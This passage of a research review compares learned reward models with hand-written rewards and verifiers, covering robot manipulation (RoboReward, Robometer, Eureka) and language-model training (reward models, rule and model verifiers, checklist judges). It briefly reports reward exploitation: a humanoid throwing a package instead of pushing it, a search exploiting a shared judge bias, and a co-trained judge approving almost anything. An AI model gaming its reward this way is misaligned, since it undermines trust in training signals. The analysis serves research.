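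But the training scenes changed along with the reward. The policies in ManiSkill practised in a single scene, while those in the world model also practised in a series of others. Tang and colleagues attribute the gain in new scenes to this extra variety. The simulator also changed, from one that computes physics to one that predicts video.

One of Tang and colleagues' results suggests that the coded reward was not the problem. When they plotted several rewards along a successful attempt in a new scene, the coded reward and the world-model reward both worked well. The comparison lacks a policy trained on the coded reward in the same variety of scenes. They could have trained one in ManiSkill, where they had already built all the scenes.

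It is also unclear how new the test scenes were. The main text describes unseen objects as well as new combinations of objects and containers, but the supplement mentions only new combinations of familiar ones, which would be an easier test.

Tang and colleagues also tried two other learned rewards inside the world model, making three in total. Both used reward regression. One predicted the coded reward from the world model's internal representation, and the other predicted it from the images with a separate small network. Policies learned more slowly with either one than with the coded reward, and succeeded far less often.

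The learned reward also appeared to help when a single policy had to learn two tasks. In ManiSkill, reinforcement learning with a separate hand-written reward for each task raised success at picking up and placing a pepper from 74% to 95%, but lowered success at moving it to a target from 77% to 64%. With the world-model reward, both improved, to 93% and 86%. Tang and colleagues explain that the two hand-written rewards were not aligned with each other, whereas the world model scored both tasks in the same way. Writing a separate formula for each task does create this difficulty, although rescaling the formulas might also have solved it.

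### Teaching a reward model what failure looks like

More recent reward models are meant to work on many robots and tasks without further training. Their developers fine-tune a vision-language model on recordings of robots. Most of these recordings show successes, so the model learns little about when to give a low score.

Lee and colleagues turned videos of successes into examples of failure in two ways. They changed the instruction paired with a video, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot was labelled as failing to clean the pot. They also cut videos short, so that the robot appeared to stop halfway. To these they added recordings with natural failures from RoboArena, a project in which people score robot policies on many tasks. They used the data to train two models, RoboReward 4B and 8B (with 4 and 8 billion parameters), which take video of a whole episode and rate the robot's progress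 from 1 to 5.

They then tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot. People had checked every test label, and none of the task descriptions appeared in RoboReward's training data. RoboReward 8B had the lowest average error, at 0.665 points on the five-point scale, narrowly ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.691. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for robotics, came eleventh with 0.906.

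Much of this test used the same kinds of artificial failure as RoboReward's training, which gives RoboReward an advantage. On the 1,000 RoboArena episodes, where the failures were natural, RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.768, compared with 0.847 for the model it was trained from. Its accuracy also varied between robots, and on one two-armed robot its error was 1.394.

The 4B model needed the artificial failures to improve on the original vision-language model. Trained without them, and so mostly on successes, it had an overall error of 1.450, compared with the original's 1.032. Its error on RoboArena was still as low as with the full data.

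Robometer, which Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, introduced two months later, learns from failed attempts that nobody has scored. In a successful demonstration, a reasonable progress score for frame $t$ out of $T$ is simply $t/T$. A failed attempt has no such obvious score, because the robot may get close to the goal and then drop the object. But it is still clear that a successful attempt at the same task was better. Robometer therefore trains on three losses at once:

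$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{success}}$$

The first trains the model to predict the progress scores, the second to pick the better of two videos, and the third to recognise when the task is complete. Some of the video pairs contain a success and a failure. Others contain the right task and a wrong one, or a normal video and one that runs partly backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work. The training set contains over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot.

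For testing, Liang and colleagues recorded 976 new trajectories at three institutions, using six embodiments (including human hands), three of which were absent from the training data. They used scales from −1 to 1 to measure how steadily scores rose during successful videos and how accurately final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts.

| Training | Scores rise during successes | Ranking of attempts |
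|---|---|---|
| Progress scores only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons added | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Smaller network without vision-language pretraining | 0.51 | 0.01 |

Adding comparisons and failures barely changed the first measure but doubled the second. Testing only on successful videos would have missed the improvement. Policies in training fail most of the time, so the ranking is probably the better guide to a reward model's usefulness.

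The last row of the table suggests that pretraining, which the earlier theorems did not cover, matters a great deal for new scenes and robots. But the network in that row was also much smaller, so size may explain part of the difference.

On the same recordings, RoboReward 4B scored 0.50 for ranking and RoboReward 8B scored 0.47. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so both its method and its larger dataset seem to have helped. TOPReward (2026) scored 0.13. It asks an existing vision-language model whether the robot has completed the task and uses the probability of "true" as the reward. RoboDopamine scored 0.45, but it is designed to use a picture of the goal, and Liang and colleagues tested it without one.

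Even Robometer improves greatly with local data. Its ranking score on a separate collection of robot failures and corrections rose from 0.44 to 0.80 after fine-tuning on about 11,000 trajectories from that collection.

### From accurate scores to successful policies

An accurate reward model need not train a good policy, because Fluri and colleagues proved that a model with a small average error can still give a high score to some rare bad behaviour. Lee and colleagues tested how closely accuracy and policy success are related in three simulated manipulation tasks, using an untrained vision-language model and several versions of it from different stages of reward training. They measured each version's error on held-out episodes, then used that version as the reward for reinforcement learning. The correlation between accuracy and policy success was 0.83.

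This is good evidence that accuracy matters, but about 31% of the variance in success remains unexplained. The models were also all versions of one network, tested on tasks like those it had trained on. Models from different developers could have similar average errors but different weaknesses.

In the same simulations, Lee and colleagues compared learned rewards with the simulator's true reward, which recorded only success or failure. On these familiar tasks, a learned model that graded progress trained policies nearly as well as the true reward, while one that predicted success or failure did much worse.

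Their real-robot experiment comes closest to a clean comparison (b) on hardware. A robot arm started from the same policy each time and trained for 6,000 steps on scores from a person, from RoboReward 8B or from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The two tasks and settings were new to RoboReward. Liang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a different robot with RoboReward 4B and Robometer. The table gives success rates over 20 trials:

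| Task | Before training | Human scores | RoboReward | Other learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a toy monkey onto a towel | 5% | 75% | 50% | 10% (Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5) |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 90% | 80% | 45% (Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5) |
| Single-stage task | 20% | Not tested | 55% | 85% (Robometer) |
| Two-stage task | 20% | Not tested | 20% | 70% (Robometer) |

RoboReward's scores helped policies improve through practice on tasks it had never seen, without a person scoring the attempts. But human scores, which are close to the true objective here, trained more successful policies on both tasks. Twenty trials are too few to establish the size of that gap. The scores also differed in form, since the person recorded only success or failure while RoboReward gave grades from 1 to 5.

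Robometer's higher figures don't show that it would outperform human scores, because the robots, tasks and starting policies were different and the comparison was with another learned reward. RoboReward may also have been at a disadvantage, because it was designed to score complete episodes. In the comparison with Robometer, it also had to guide the robot during an episode and decide when the task was finished. Liang and colleagues found that it often gave the maximum score when the robot did the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake.

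Liang and colleagues made two comparisons that are more informative about hand-specified rewards. The first used LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They trained a version of Robometer on some of the tasks, then used its reward to train policies from scratch on two others. These policies learned two to four times as efficiently as policies trained with a sparse reward, which is given only for success.

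Here a learned reward clearly outperformed a correct hand-specified one on tasks that were new to the reward model. The advantage was in learning speed, not final performance. Liang and colleagues chose these two tasks because the sparse reward eventually leads to nearly 100% success on them. The result fits the theory of substitute rewards, but the experiment did not include a hand-written shaping reward. In the point task by Szot and colleagues, a learned reward beat a sparse reward but lost to one based on distance.

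The second comparison used a real robot of a type missing from Robometer's training data. The policies learned from a fixed set of recordings, some by experts and some deliberately noisy. Across two tasks, policies trained on Robometer's reward succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as those trained on the better of two alternatives, a sparse reward and RoboReward, which performed about equally well. Liang and colleagues tried three discount factors with each reward, so the result doesn't depend on a setting that happened to suit Robometer. Again, though, the hand-specified sparse reward gave no credit for partial progress.

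Robometer takes only images as input, so it can't detect a weak grip or excessive force until the consequences are visible. Its developers also warn that it may miss rare kinds of failure.

### Reward code written by language models

Reward code written by a language model falls between learned and hand-specified rewards. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known system for producing it. Eureka gives a language model a description of the task and asks for several reward functions. It trains a policy on each, keeps the best reward, and shows the language model statistics on how each part of that reward behaved during training. The language model then writes improved versions, and the cycle repeats. Ma and colleagues reported that Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of tasks across 29 simulated environments.

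This cycle's weakness is that Eureka never observes what the robot does. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, by a different team (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a simulated humanoid instructed to push a package to a target while maintaining contact with it. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package to the target instead, and this counted as a success.

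The Reward Design Agent splits the instruction into subtasks and uses a vision-language model to analyse videos of each trained policy. In one round, the humanoid leaned on the package with its torso. The model's feedback was that both hands were not in firm contact, and the system rewrote the reward to give credit for moving the package forward only while both hands touched it.

Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of reward on 12 tabletop tasks in ManiSkill and four humanoid tasks. They measured each policy's success rate and had GPT-4.1 score from videos how well the policy had followed the instruction. They rescaled these scores to run from 0 to 1.

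| Reward | Tabletop: success | Tabletop: follows instruction | Humanoid: success | Humanoid: follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 90% | 0.95 | 42% | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 87% | 0.87 | 52% | 0.47 |
| Human-written, with intermediate rewards | 74% | 0.68 | 5% | 0.16 |
| Human-written, success only | 17% | 0.28 | 0% | 0.07 |

The human-written rewards came from the benchmarks themselves, so this is a comparison with real hand-specified rewards, including ones that pay for partial progress. The language models' code did better on both sets of tasks. (For the humanoid tasks, the text of the paper gives human-written rewards 8% and 0.25 instead of the figures in its chart, which doesn't change the ranking.)

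However, the automated systems had many more attempts. The Reward Design Agent ran five rounds, with four candidate rewards per round on the tabletop tasks and eight on the humanoid tasks, and kept the best result. The human-written rewards were not revised in this way. On two tasks that Lee and colleagues studied in detail, average success rose from 20% with one candidate per round to 100% with eight. An engineer who could also watch the videos and rewrite the reward 20 or 40 times would be a stronger baseline.

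The scores for following instructions also need caution, because GPT-5 wrote the rewards and judged the videos during the search, and another OpenAI model judged the final policies. If both models misjudge pushing in the same way, the search will exploit that error and it will not be visible in the final score. Throwing a package is easy to tell apart from pushing it, so a shared error is unlikely to explain the whole advantage over Eureka.

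In the original Eureka experiments and those with the Reward Design Agent, the system wrote a reward for a particular task, trained a policy on it in simulation, and evaluated the policy on the same task. Neither set of experiments tested whether the rewards or policies transfer to new environments. A later version of Eureka, DrEureka (2024), addressed the move from simulation to real robots. For a new task, these systems would normally write a new reward, which is quick if a good simulator exists.

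Reward code has practical advantages over a large model that scores images. Lee and colleagues note that it runs quickly in thousands of parallel simulations, and that people can inspect and correct it. But the code usually reads object positions from the simulator. On a robot that has only a camera, a separate vision system would have to estimate those positions, and its mistakes in unfamiliar scenes would make the reward inaccurate.

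## Language and dialogue experiments: reward models against rules and verifiers

A program has access to everything a language model writes, so a hand-specified reward doesn't have to rely on a camera's view of the result. But a program can compute very little of what people want from a text. For example, it can check a number against an answer key but not whether advice is sensible. Developers therefore tend to use verifiers for mathematics and code and reward models for conversation, so most comparisons of the two types of reward also compare different kinds of prompt.

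### Booking systems and summaries

Researchers first compared the two kinds of reward in task-oriented dialogue systems, which help a user find a restaurant or book a hotel. The usual hand-written reward gives the system points for completing the user's task and deducts a little for each turn. Computing it requires knowing the user's goal, which is specified for a simulated user but not for a real caller.

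In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) trained a dialogue policy with real users. Their system learned to predict whether a conversation had succeeded, asked the user only when the prediction was uncertain, and used the result to train the policy. Like the success classifier that Nair and colleagues built for their insertion robot, this learned reward was used because nobody could compute the true one, so there was no correct formula to compare it with.

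In *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019) compared a learned reward with a coded one. They used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward for each turn from recorded human conversations. Policies trained on this reward completed more tasks for simulated users than policies trained on a coded reward for task success. Shaping is a natural explanation, since a reward for each turn gives more guidance than one that depends mainly on the outcome. But the policies were tested on the same kind of simulated users they were trained with, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would generalise better to other kinds of users.

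The traditional automatic score for summaries is ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then generated many summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE or reward model score. As the number of candidates grew, human-judged quality stopped improving sooner, and at a lower level, with ROUGE than with the reward model.

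In "Learning to summarize from human feedback", a policy trained on the reward model using Reddit posts was also used to summarise news articles, without any further training. People preferred its summaries to those of policies that had only imitated human-written summaries of Reddit posts. This shows transfer to a new kind of text, but it doesn't establish which reward transfers better, because the comparison on news didn't include a policy trained on ROUGE.

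### The same prompts under two rewards

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately. Most of their runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that had not been trained as an assistant. Every run used the same learning algorithm and made 15 passes over 5,000 prompts.

The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web (mostly in science and engineering), and open-ended chat requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project. All but the chat requests have reference answers.

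For mathematics, the verifier was a fixed rule that gave 1 if the final answer was equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For web questions, it was General-Verifier, a small language model that compares the final answer with the reference. The alternative to both was Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on preference data, which scores the whole response without using a reference answer.

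In the table of results, MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems, GPQA has 198 graduate-level science questions, and MBPP has 399 short programming tasks. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard give win rates against older versions of GPT-4 on open-ended requests, as judged by another language model. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for response length.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | GPQA | MBPP | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
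|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 43.4 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier (rule) | 79.8 | 43.4 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 49.0 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier (model) | 77.6 | 38.9 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 49.0 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

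The two mathematics runs used the same problems in the same order, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reward. One run used a learned reward model and the other used a verifier, a rule that is close to the true objective, at least for problems with a single correct answer. The reward-model run scored one point lower on MATH500, a difference of five problems. That is too small to matter, because two runs of another configuration that differed only in random seed were 2 points apart. Outside the subject of the training, the reward-model run did somewhat better on open-ended requests and the verifier run did somewhat better on programming.

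On web questions, changing the reward made a much larger difference to conversation scores, 12.7 points on AlpacaEval and 7.8 on Arena-Hard. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward matters mainly when responses to a prompt can differ in more than the final answer. For example, answers to a web question about economics can contain good or bad explanations, but General-Verifier does not score the explanation.

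Training on chat prompts with the reward model gave the best conversational scores, but there is no matching verifier run because these prompts have no reference answers to check. The verifier run on mathematics differs in both prompts and reward, and it scores 31.3 points lower on AlpacaEval. Switching that run to the reward model adds 4.4 points, and then replacing the mathematics prompts with chat adds the other 26.9. Starting from the verifier run on web questions, changing the reward adds 12.7 points and changing the prompts adds 13.4.

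Much of the advantage of learned rewards here therefore comes from making more prompts usable for training. Similarly, the robot policies that Tang and colleagues trained on a learned reward were also trained in more scenes. This is a practical benefit, but it means that a policy trained on chat has simply been trained on what AlpacaEval measures.

### From chat to mathematics

Mathematics is a stronger test of the chat run's generalisation, because only 4.4% of its prompts were about mathematics or statistics and none of its rewards depended on a reference answer. It still scored 79.2 on MATH500, almost as much as the run trained on mathematics with a verifier. It fell behind on AIME, a much harder American competition, with 11.7% against that run's 14.3%.

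Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness from its preference data. Or the base model may already have been able to solve these problems, and needed only a little training of almost any sensible kind to do so reliably. The timing favours this second explanation. After the first of 15 passes, the model trained on mathematics with the verifier already scored 75.6 on MATH500, and the model trained on chat with the reward model scored 77.2. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts gave 76.4.

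Better formatting explains only part of the improvement. In Yin and colleagues' analysis, only 1.8% of the base model's responses had correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of responses to about 20% in both runs. But the ability emerged so easily that these results are little evidence of how well either reward would teach a new one.

Repeating the experiment with other starting models shows which differences are stable. These are the results of training on the same mathematics prompts, with the verifier's score first and the reward model's second:

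| Starting model | MATH500 | MBPP | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 79.8 / 78.8 | 61.1 / 57.6 | 29.9 / 34.3 | 64.2 / 65.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 82.4 / 79.8 | 65.7 / 66.4 | 35.6 / 39.1 | 69.0 / 74.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 46.8 / 47.8 | 56.6 / 54.4 | 23.3 / 29.9 | 27.2 / 31.4 |

Training with the reward model always produced the policy that was better at conversation, even when the training prompts were unrelated to conversation. In mathematics and programming, the better reward varied by model. The Llama model, which had already been trained as an assistant, gained only 3 or 4 points on MATH500 from either reward, so the large gains in mathematics from training on chat may be specific to Qwen's base models.

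### How far to trust the conversation scores

These win rates would be inflated for the reward-model runs if the judge shared a bias with the reward model. Yin and colleagues checked for this by having a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judge three of the runs. The chat run's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 21.9, and the score for the mathematics run with a verifier fell from 29.9 to 8.9. The order stayed the same, but the chat run's lead over the mathematics run shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0 on AlpacaEval and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard.

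The second judge did not score the reward-model runs on mathematics or web questions, so the two comparisons that isolate the reward rely on the first judge alone. A bias large enough to halve the larger leads could account for much of a 4-point difference, although the consistency across starting models is some reassurance.

Length is a less likely explanation. The chat run wrote longer answers, with a median of 729 tokens (word fragments) on AlpacaEval against about 440 for the verifier runs. But when Yin and colleagues adjusted the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting, the chat run still led by 77.0 to 62.8. On mathematics prompts, the policy trained with the reward model wrote slightly shorter answers than the one trained with the verifier and still won more often.

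Two smaller reward models from the same Skywork family gave similar results on Arena-Hard, though lower ones on AlpacaEval (about 54 instead of 61). All three learned from the same preference data, so they could easily share a bias. Reward models built by different teams vary much more, so a result with one good reward model is a poor guide to what an arbitrary one would do. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained the same Llama model on the same chat prompts with three reward models. Its average score on three conversation benchmarks rose from 11.5 to 35.4 with their usual reward model and to 39.0 with Skywork-Reward-V2, but only to 14.8 with a weaker one called ArmoRM.

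Yin and colleagues' runs were also short, with 60 rounds of updates each, and trained on single responses of at most 3,072 tokens, without long reasoning or tool use. Longer training gives a policy more opportunity to exploit errors in a reward model. They ran most configurations only once, and the scores were still changing when training stopped. On AlpacaEval, the chat run rose from 45.1 after 10 passes to 61.2 after 15.

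### What verifiers carry into other domains

The strongest evidence for verifiers in Yin and colleagues' experiments comes from programming. The mathematics problems and web questions used for training each included at most a handful of programming tasks, so scores on the programming test MBPP measure transfer. With training on web questions, the verifier run scored 6.1 points higher than the reward-model run on MBPP, or 24 tasks, and led by about as much on HumanEval, another programming test. The chat run also scored lower on MBPP than both verifier runs, although about a quarter of its prompts were about technology and computing.

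One possible reason is that code, like a mathematics answer, either works or doesn't, and training on correctness alone encourages the care that both require. The reward model also rewards qualities that don't help a program run. During training on mathematics prompts with the reward model, the MBPP score fell from 62.7 after one pass to 57.6 after 15. With the verifier, it stayed at about 61 from the fifth pass onwards. However, the 8-billion-parameter model weakens this evidence, because after training on mathematics prompts it did slightly better on both programming tests with the reward model than with the verifier.

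The model trained on web questions with the verifier, however, scored 4.5 points below the base model on GPQA, a test of science questions, although many of the web questions were also about science. GPQA is a noisy measure. This run had scored 53.5 after five passes, and two runs with different seeds elsewhere in the study differed by 4 points.

Verifiers also improved conversation far more than the comparison with reward models suggests. Training on mathematics with a fixed rule raised the Arena-Hard score from 26.5 to 64.2. Part of this gain must come from finishing responses within the length limit, which the base model hit in 25.6% of its Arena-Hard responses and the trained model in only 3.2%. Whether this counts as good generalisation depends on whether we compare the policy with its starting point or with a policy trained for conversation.

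Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that skills learned from verifiers do not generalise well to chat. They used a reward model to train models on about 7,500 chat prompts, and had them write a plan before each answer. These models beat four others trained to reason about mathematics, usually by a wide margin. However, three of those four had learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions, not from a verifier.

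The fourth model, SimpleRL-Zoo, is more informative because it was trained with a verifier from Qwen2.5-7B, the same base model that Bhaskar and colleagues trained directly on their reward model. WildBench, one of their conversation tests, is scored from −100 to 100, and the others are scored from 0 to 100.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | WildBench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard (version 2) | Creative writing |
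|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −65.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 39.1 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 4.9 | 35.4 | 8.5 | 53.2 |
| Chat, reward model, no plan | 13.4 | 48.4 | 8.8 | 50.7 |
| Chat, reward model, with plan | 22.2 | 54.0 | 10.8 | 54.0 |

The policy trained with a reward model did clearly better on the first two tests. On the other two, a policy trained only on mathematics did about as well as one trained on chat. This version of Arena-Hard includes many questions about mathematics and code, but the creative writing test does not. The projects used different training recipes, so we can't attribute the differences in scores to the reward alone. The results are still evidence against the idea that training with a verifier leaves a model unable to do anything else.

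With the same prompts and reward model, planning before answering also raised the average on the three conversation tests from 23.5 to 29.0. Human raters preferred one of the planning models to its counterpart without a plan, so the benefit isn't limited to scores from automatic judges. Comparing a reasoning model trained on one reward with a non-reasoning model trained on the other would therefore attribute the effect of the reasoning to the reward.

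Chat training can damage other abilities. In Bhaskar and colleagues' ablation, Skywork-Reward-V2 produced the best conversation scores but lowered the score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, from 61.1 to 47.7. Scores on a test of obscure facts and a test of following instructions rose by about 3 points each. The 13-point loss on MMLU-Redux doesn't fit Bhaskar and colleagues' statement that a strong reward model can maintain performance outside chat. The cause could be as simple as a change in how the model presents multiple-choice answers, but an engineer deploying the model would still have to deal with it.

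### Using both rewards

Since the two rewards have different strengths, Yin and colleagues tried combining them. They trained on equal amounts of mathematics and chat, and always scored the chat with the reward model. Scoring the mathematics with the verifier instead of the reward model raised MATH500 from 78.6 to 81.0 and AIME from 12.9% to 14.1%, but lowered AlpacaEval from 54.0 to 46.5. A second run that used the reward model throughout scored 80.6 on MATH500, 14.4% on AIME and 52.5 on AlpacaEval. Compared with this run, most of the verifier's apparent benefit to mathematics disappears, but it still seems to make conversation worse.

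Using the rewards one after the other worked better. A model trained first on mathematics with the verifier and then on chat with the reward model reached 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard. Both scores were slightly higher than the best from any single stage of training with the same verifiers and reward model. Training in the opposite order gave 80.4 and 80.2. The two-stage models had twice as much training as the others, so the improvement could come from the extra training as well as from combining the rewards.

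### Verifiers that are themselves models

A fixed rule can fail even in the domain it was written for. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, created about 249,000 problems whose answers are equations, matrices and other complicated expressions. Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based checker, often rejects correct answers written in an unfamiliar form. For example, it can reject an answer because the imaginary unit $i$ is italic instead of upright as in the reference, or because a product uses the index $m$ where the reference uses $n$.

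People then settled 168 disputes between the rule-based Math-Verify and OpenAI's model o3, and agreed with o3 in 94% of them. Because the test contains only disputes, it doesn't measure how often Math-Verify is wrong overall. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore also trained policies with different verifiers, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained on either competition problems, which mostly have numerical answers, or their own problems, whose answers are harder to check. Every verifier compared the final answer with the same reference answer, so only the reward varied within each training set. Scores are averaged over eight sets of test problems.

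| Verifier | Trained on competition problems: average | Trained on harder-to-check problems: average | Trained on harder-to-check problems: AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.3 | 13.3 | 12.5 |
| Math-Verify (rule) | 28.7 | 16.3 | 5.5 |
| General-Verifier (small model) | 29.9 | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (large model) | 30.5 | 31.8 | 22.7 |

The choice of verifier hardly mattered for numerical answers but determined whether training worked for complicated ones. The rule's errors on harder-to-check problems also hurt the policy on AIME, where the answers are whole numbers that any of these verifiers can check. After training on the harder-to-check problems with the rule, the policy scored less than half as much on AIME as the untrained model.

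General-Verifier did even worse, although it had agreed with people in 83% of the disputes and the rule had agreed with them in only 6%. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even slight imperfections in a verifier can ruin training. The type of error may matter more than the number of errors. Rejecting correct answers slows learning by withholding rewards, while accepting wrong ones teaches the policy to give wrong answers. General-Verifier accepted 93% of the equivalent answers in the test, but about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong.

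Yin and colleagues also used General-Verifier for web questions. Their policy improved with it on almost every test, presumably because those answers are easier to compare. But because General-Verifier is itself learned, their comparison on web questions was between two learned rewards, one of which had a reference answer. Only their comparison on mathematics was between a learned reward and a fixed rule, and there the effect on conversation was much smaller.

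### Judges that reason before they score

In a second set of experiments, Aggarwal and colleagues compared verifiers with two kinds of learned reward: Skywork-Reward-V2, which returns a number without explanation, and a 32-billion-parameter language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a score. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model that had already been trained extensively. They trained it further on either 3,000 mathematics problems that Math-Verify could check reliably or 3,000 that it could not. The first two columns of figures give average accuracy in five mathematics competitions, and the last gives accuracy on physics problems.

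| Reward | Easy-to-check training: mathematics | Hard-to-check training: mathematics | Hard-to-check training: physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.20 | 35.20 | 15.57 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 37.33 | 35.96 | 16.93 |
| Math-Verify (rule) | 39.63 | 35.67 | 15.95 |
| Reasoning judge, no reference answer | 41.18 | 43.41 | 18.75 |
| Reasoning judge, with reference answer | 40.87 | 43.24 | 19.36 |

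On easy-to-check problems, the rule beat Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model that Yin and colleagues had also used. This fits Yin and colleagues' AIME results for the 4-billion-parameter model, where the verifier's advantage in mathematics was largest on the hardest problems. On hard-to-check problems, neither the rule nor the reward model achieved much.

The reasoning judge beat the rule even on problems that the rule could check. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that the judge reads the whole solution and can penalise mistakes along the way. None of the policies were trained on physics, so the last column tests transfer. The judge also produced the best policy there, though the gain over the untrained model was under 4 points.

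The judge had far more knowledge built into it than the rule did. It was almost 20 times the size of the policy and was trained on labels from an even larger model, so some of the gain may come from passing on that larger model's knowledge of mathematics. But the benefit doesn't depend entirely on a stronger model. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own responses, without any training as a judge, the average after training on hard-to-check problems still rose to 38.84.

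The judge had trouble with unfamiliar policies. Aggarwal and colleagues trained it on responses from Qwen3-1.7B, the policy it would later score. When they trained judges on responses from other models instead, the policy's average fell from 43.41 to about 41, slightly below the 41.88 it reached with a judge that had no special training. Leike and colleagues' worry about reward models encountering unfamiliar states also seems to apply to judges that reason.

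### A learned checklist against an exact rule

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) used about 56,000 prompts to compare a learned reward with an exact one. Each prompt combined several requirements that a program can check, such as writing exactly three bullet points and avoiding a certain word.

For the learned reward, a language model turned each prompt into a checklist of $K$ yes-or-no requirements, and a second model judged each of them. The reward was the share of requirements met:

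$$R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_k$$

where $\rho_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that the response meets requirement $k$ and 0 otherwise. A response that meets two requirements out of three earns 2/3, whereas a strict pass-or-fail reward would give it nothing.

Dash and colleagues prove that if the judge's errors on different items are independent, the variance of this reward over $K$ checklist items is at most $1/(4K)$, so longer checklists make it less noisy. However, the reward is biased towards incomplete responses, which get partial credit although they have failed. In their tests, a large judge recognised 86% of the requirements that were met, but only 55% of fully correct responses when it had to give a single verdict on the whole response.

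The exact reward came from the same kind of program that scores IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions. Dash and colleagues trained the model Command R7B with each reward, then tested it on IFEval and on mathematics, which the training prompts did not include.

| Reward | IFEval | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 73.9 | 87.6 | 35.7 | 27.3 |
| Learned checklist, smaller judge | 84.2 | 89.6 | 39.3 | 28.7 |
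| Learned checklist, larger judge | 85.0 | 90.2 | 40.0 | 28.5 |
| Exact rule | 88.9 | 87.8 | 36.8 | 28.0 |

The policy trained with the exact rule scored about 4 points higher on the task the rule defined, but the policy trained with the learned reward did better on the task that neither had trained for. We would expect this if the rule perfectly measures something narrow. A checklist written from the whole prompt can cover the substance of the request as well as its format, so it may also reward good answers.

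The advantage in mathematics is small, though. It is 12 problems out of 500 on MATH500, and each AIME exam has only 30 problems. Dash and colleagues also tried several learning rates for each reward and reported the best run, so the figures partly reflect luck. Partial credit could also explain the difference. If so, a hand-written rule that gave credit for each requirement separately might transfer just as well.

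How well the learned reward worked depended heavily on the judge. In shorter runs, the larger judge raised IFEval to 84.0, but using the untrained policy as the judge brought no improvement. When the judge kept changing along with the policy, the score fell to 55.1 because the judge learned to approve almost anything.

Most of the remaining gap to the exact rule came from the generated checklists. With the larger judge, replacing them with the true list of requirements raised the IFEval score from 84.0 to 86.6, close to the exact rule's 87.2 at the same stage. The judge was fairly accurate at checking whether a response met a requirement, but working out the requirements from the prompt was harder. For these prompts, a person had already written the requirements into the exact rule.

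## Tests in which learned rewards fail or are exploited

General-Verifier agreed with people in most of the disputes that Aggarwal and colleagues examined, yet it ruined policies trained with it on problems that were harder to check. Other researchers have provoked similar failures on purpose, mostly in small environments where they know the true reward and can work out what went wrong. Many of their tests don't change the environment, but they still matter for generalisation because a reward that fails where it was learned can hardly be relied on elsewhere.

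### Training data that are too narrow

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) found that a network could learn the wrong rule even when its labels came straight from the true reward, which should be the easiest case for learning a reward.

In their main test, an agent had to reach a goal block that appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner of a grid. The true reward was 1 for covering the block and 0 otherwise. They recorded an expert policy and used reward regression to train a network to predict the reward from the images before and after each move. On moves like the expert's, its predictions closely matched the true reward.

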